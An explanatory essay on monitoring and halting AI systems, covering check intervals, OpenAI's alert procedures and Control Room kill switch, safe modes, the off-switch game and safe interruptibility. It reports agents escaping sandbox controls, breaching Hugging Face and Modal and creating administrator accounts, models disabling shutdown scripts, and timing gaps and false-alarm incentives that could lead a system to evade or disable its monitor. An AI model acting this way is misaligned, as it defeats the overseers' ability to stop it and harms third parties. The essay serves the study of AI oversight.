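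A designer can avoid a race between the monitor and the robot by holding every action until the monitor approves it. If the robot takes 1,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, it will spend more than eight hours a day waiting. Holding only the irreversible actions, say 20 a day, would reduce the wait to ten minutes, but someone has to specify which actions those are. This is difficult because some actions can be reversed only for a while, such as turning off the heating on a January night, which can kill someone by morning.

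### The uncertified window

The choice between waiting and carrying on also arises when the main system changes its own program. If the system does not wait for the monitor's verdict, the new version acts before the check is complete. Gumbau Mezquita calls this interval the *uncertified window*. It lasts at least as long as the check. Because any check takes some time, the problem arises with fast monitors as well as slow ones.

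The time lost to waiting depends on how often the system changes. With a three-hour check, a nightly update leaves the robot idle for an eighth of the day. If it rewrote itself after every hour of work, it would be idle three-quarters of the time. If it kept working during the checks instead, it would always be running a version that had not been fully checked. The check on its noon version, for example, would finish at three o'clock, two hours after the robot had replaced that version.

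A third arrangement is to keep the old version working until the new one passes its checks. Software companies often do something like this, and the only drawback is that improvements arrive later. It suits a robot that receives updates from its maker. It is harder to use with a system that learns continuously as it works, because there is no finished version to check.

Gumbau Mezquita also notes that waiting solves only the timing problem. If the check is unreliable, the resident has waited three hours for a result that may be wrong.

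A language model can also form a new plan without any change to its program, and act on it until the next check. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for its most advanced training runs and its internal coding work, OpenAI checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. One turn can contain many actions, so the company is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. An agent that began an attack just after a check would still have up to half an hour before the next one.

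### OpenAI's alert and pause procedure

The Hugging Face incident shows that detection can take days. During security tests, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in.

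Detection was slow, and OpenAI also made mistakes in responding to alerts. On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity, which they traced to agents in one of the tests. The alert came in time, but the staff on call wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI successfully stopped the agents by taking the affected service offline and revoking their credentials. However, it resumed the tests on 7 July before it understood what the agents had been doing, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

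In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the procedure OpenAI adopted afterwards, staff must pause a test unless they can rule out a problem. OpenAI aims to alert them within 30 minutes of its monitor flagging something, and they then have another 30 minutes to identify a false alarm before they must pause the activity. The most serious alerts page people at any hour. OpenAI also said it was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, much as a watchdog timer resets a computer that has stopped responding.

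OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity to find out whether the new system would have been fast enough in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had used their full 30 minutes, they would have had more than 29 hours left before the breach.

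The result is encouraging, but it probably makes the system look better than it is. OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve its monitor's detection of this type of behaviour, so the replay did not test the monitor on an unfamiliar attack. Hugging Face was also not the first victim. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents ran their own code in a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. An alert only a little more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come too late for Modal's customer.

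A real incident in September gives better evidence. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to Business Today, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. This restart was more cautious than the one in July, when staff blocked the weaknesses they knew about and the agents found others.

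If OpenAI meets all its targets, an attack that begins just after a check could still continue for about 90 minutes: 30 until the next check, 30 until the alert and 30 for the decision. That is fast enough to stop a plan that takes 30 hours, but some steps in July took much less time. On 11 July, agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 and had shared production credentials with other agents by 05:04, 26 minutes later.

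### From alerting people to halting automatically

In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) still described a system that alerts people so that they can intervene. In November, the company announced a way to carry out the halt much faster. The system in OpenAI's *Control Room* stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

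1. When a researcher starts a job, the job gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, which asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
3. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request.
4. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the software refuses all its later requests.

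The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from *caching*. The software briefly stores recent permissions so it doesn't have to check every request with Control Room, and a job can continue until its stored permission expires. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce 3,500 more tokens in 35 seconds, which is enough for many commands. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests, which engineers call *failing closed*. This prevents an agent from escaping control by crashing the service, but it also lets an ordinary fault stop every job. That is usually acceptable in a research laboratory, where a halted job wastes time and money, but it would be much less acceptable if the jobs included running an intensive-care ward.

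The Insider reports that the model monitoring a training run can send Control Room the order to stop, so it can halt the run without waiting for a person. This saves far more time than a faster switch does, because a person may take half an hour to decide. But it also removes the person who might have recognised a false alarm, and false alarms far outnumber true ones when dangerous plans are rare.

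CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

### Systems with no single plug

A person can unplug a household robot, but advanced AI systems run on many computers at once. Axios notes that a company can turn off individual servers but has "no single plug to pull". Suppose 1,000 copies of a system are running and each stop command has a 99.9% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is only about 37%, and one remaining copy might be able to start more.

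Control Room partly solves this problem because every job needs continuing permission. Nobody has to deliver a stop command to each copy, since a copy without permission gets no more output. Chip licences work on the same principle. But this works only where the software running the model checks for permission. If someone copied the model to a computer outside OpenAI's control, the software there could leave out the check. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system.

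Stopping the model may also leave other programs running. CIOL notes that the research process behind a terminated job can continue without further output from the model. If the model has already started a program that deletes files, that program can finish without it. In June, agents had also created administrator accounts on one of OpenAI's internal services, and these could outlast the test run. Similarly, if the household robot had ordered rat poison with instructions for a neighbour to put it in the sugar bowl, cutting the robot's power wouldn't cancel the order or the instructions.

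A complete halt therefore has to deal with whatever the main system has already started. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it on a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. MuleSoft claims the block works even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials would disable accounts and services that still depend on them, but it can't recall a message that somebody has already read.

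### Halting, blocking and falling back

Halting the main system is the simplest response, but a monitor can also block a single action or switch the system to a *safe mode*, a limited way of operating that engineers prepared in advance. The table compares the three.

| Situation | Halt completely | Block one action | Switch to a safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is about to hand over ten tablets | The resident doesn't get the tablets, or any other help | The robot keeps the tablets but can try another plan | The robot puts the tablets down and calls a nurse |
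| The robot is steadying the resident on the stairs | She may fall | Blocking its next step may leave her stranded | The robot helps her to the landing and then stops |
| A self-driving car is on a motorway | Another car may hit it from behind | The car stays in its lane | The car slows down and pulls over |
| A program controls a patient's ventilator | The patient may stop breathing | The program can't apply a dangerous setting | The ventilator returns to settings that a doctor approved |

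Blocking a single action does the least damage when the monitor is wrong. But if the monitor is right, the main system is still running and may find another way to carry out its plan, so blocking suits an isolated mistake better than a persistent aim.

A safe mode is often the best choice for machines that people depend on, but something has to operate it. For example, a robot may be helping a frail person down the stairs when the monitor intervenes. If the robot's main system helps the person to the landing before stopping, the person's safety depends on a system that the monitor has just flagged as dangerous. A separate, simple controller, as in Sha's Simplex design, avoids this problem but may not be able to help the person down the stairs.

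The safe mode can also be wrong for the situation. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking the road, but the taxi's software hadn't detected that she was underneath.

Stopping software halfway through a task can also do damage. If an agent is moving medical records from one database to another, a sudden halt might leave some records in neither. Engineers can prevent this by making the agent copy and check all the records before it deletes any. A safe halt therefore often depends on the design of the main system as well as the monitor.

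OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that automatically stop activity by the company's Astra models that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then get a chance to review the action and continue. When another company's software uses the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A review makes these interruptions less disruptive, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished and may be inclined to approve the action.

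### The off-switch game

The timing condition assumes that the main system doesn't interfere with the halt. In tests described in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, some language models disabled a shutdown script even after clear instructions to allow shutdown. Most tasks are easier to finish if the system is still running, so it could resist shutdown without fearing death.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The robot wants what a certain person wants, but it doesn't know how much a proposed action is worth to that person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

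Let U be the value of the action to the person, with 0 as the value of switching off. A rational person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. The robot's three choices are then worth

- E[U] if it acts immediately,
- 0 if it switches itself off,
- E[max(U, 0)] if it lets the person decide,

where E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. The third value is never lower than the other two, because the person removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

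Suppose the robot plans to change the time of the resident's medicine. It estimates a 70% chance that the change is worth 60 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −100. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12. Letting her decide has an expected value of 0.7 × 60 = 42, since she will switch the robot off if the change is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working.

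The robot has less reason to let her decide as it becomes more confident that the change is good. If it is 99% sure, acting is worth 58.4 and letting her decide is worth 59.4. A small chance that she will make a mistake could outweigh that difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot may have a reason to bypass a person who doesn't choose rationally.

The same calculation applies if a watchdog makes the decision. If it stops 90% of harmful changes and 1% of good ones, submitting to it is worth about 58.7 to the confident robot, slightly more than acting immediately. If it stops 2% of good changes instead, submitting is worth about 58.1, and the robot would do better to avoid it. False alarms can therefore give even a well-meaning robot a reason to interfere with its monitor.

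A more basic objection is that the game assumes the robot wants what the person wants. A robot whose goal is to get the nephew his inheritance gains nothing from the resident's judgement, because her objection to being poisoned doesn't change how much the inheritance is worth to the nephew. The watchdog is supposed to protect her when the robot's goals are wrong, but in that case the game gives the robot no reason to cooperate. A robot that aims to do what she wants but is confidently wrong about what that is would be nearly as bad, since it will consider her objection a mistake.

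### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how interruptions during training can affect what a robot learns. A robot that learns from rewards may learn to avoid situations in which people keep interrupting it, or to prevent the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong call a robot *safely interruptible* if the interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it.

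Whether a robot learns to avoid being halted can depend on a small detail of its learning method. Suppose a job in the kitchen earns a reward of 10 and a job in the living room earns 7, but the monitor halts the robot on half of its visits to the kitchen, and it then earns nothing. One standard method, Sarsa, values the kitchen by what the robot does there, including the forced halts. That average is 5, so the robot learns to stay in the living room. Another method, Q-learning, values the kitchen by the best action available there. As long as the robot sometimes finishes the kitchen job, it learns that this action is worth 10 and keeps going to the kitchen despite the halts.

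Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including that the system keeps trying all its options often enough. They also showed how to modify Sarsa so that it is safely interruptible too. They were less sure about methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Companies commonly use such methods to train language models, so the result doesn't automatically apply to those models.

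Safe interruptibility removes one reason for the robot to resist the monitor but doesn't give it a reason to protect the monitor, so the robot might still disable it by accident, for instance by unplugging it to charge a vacuum cleaner. The halts also don't teach the robot to behave better. If its rewards favour giving the resident ten tablets, it will keep trying however often the monitor stops it, so the monitor will have to succeed every time.

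The robot also learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it, so it would set off down the stairs with the resident on its arm even if the monitor usually halts it halfway.
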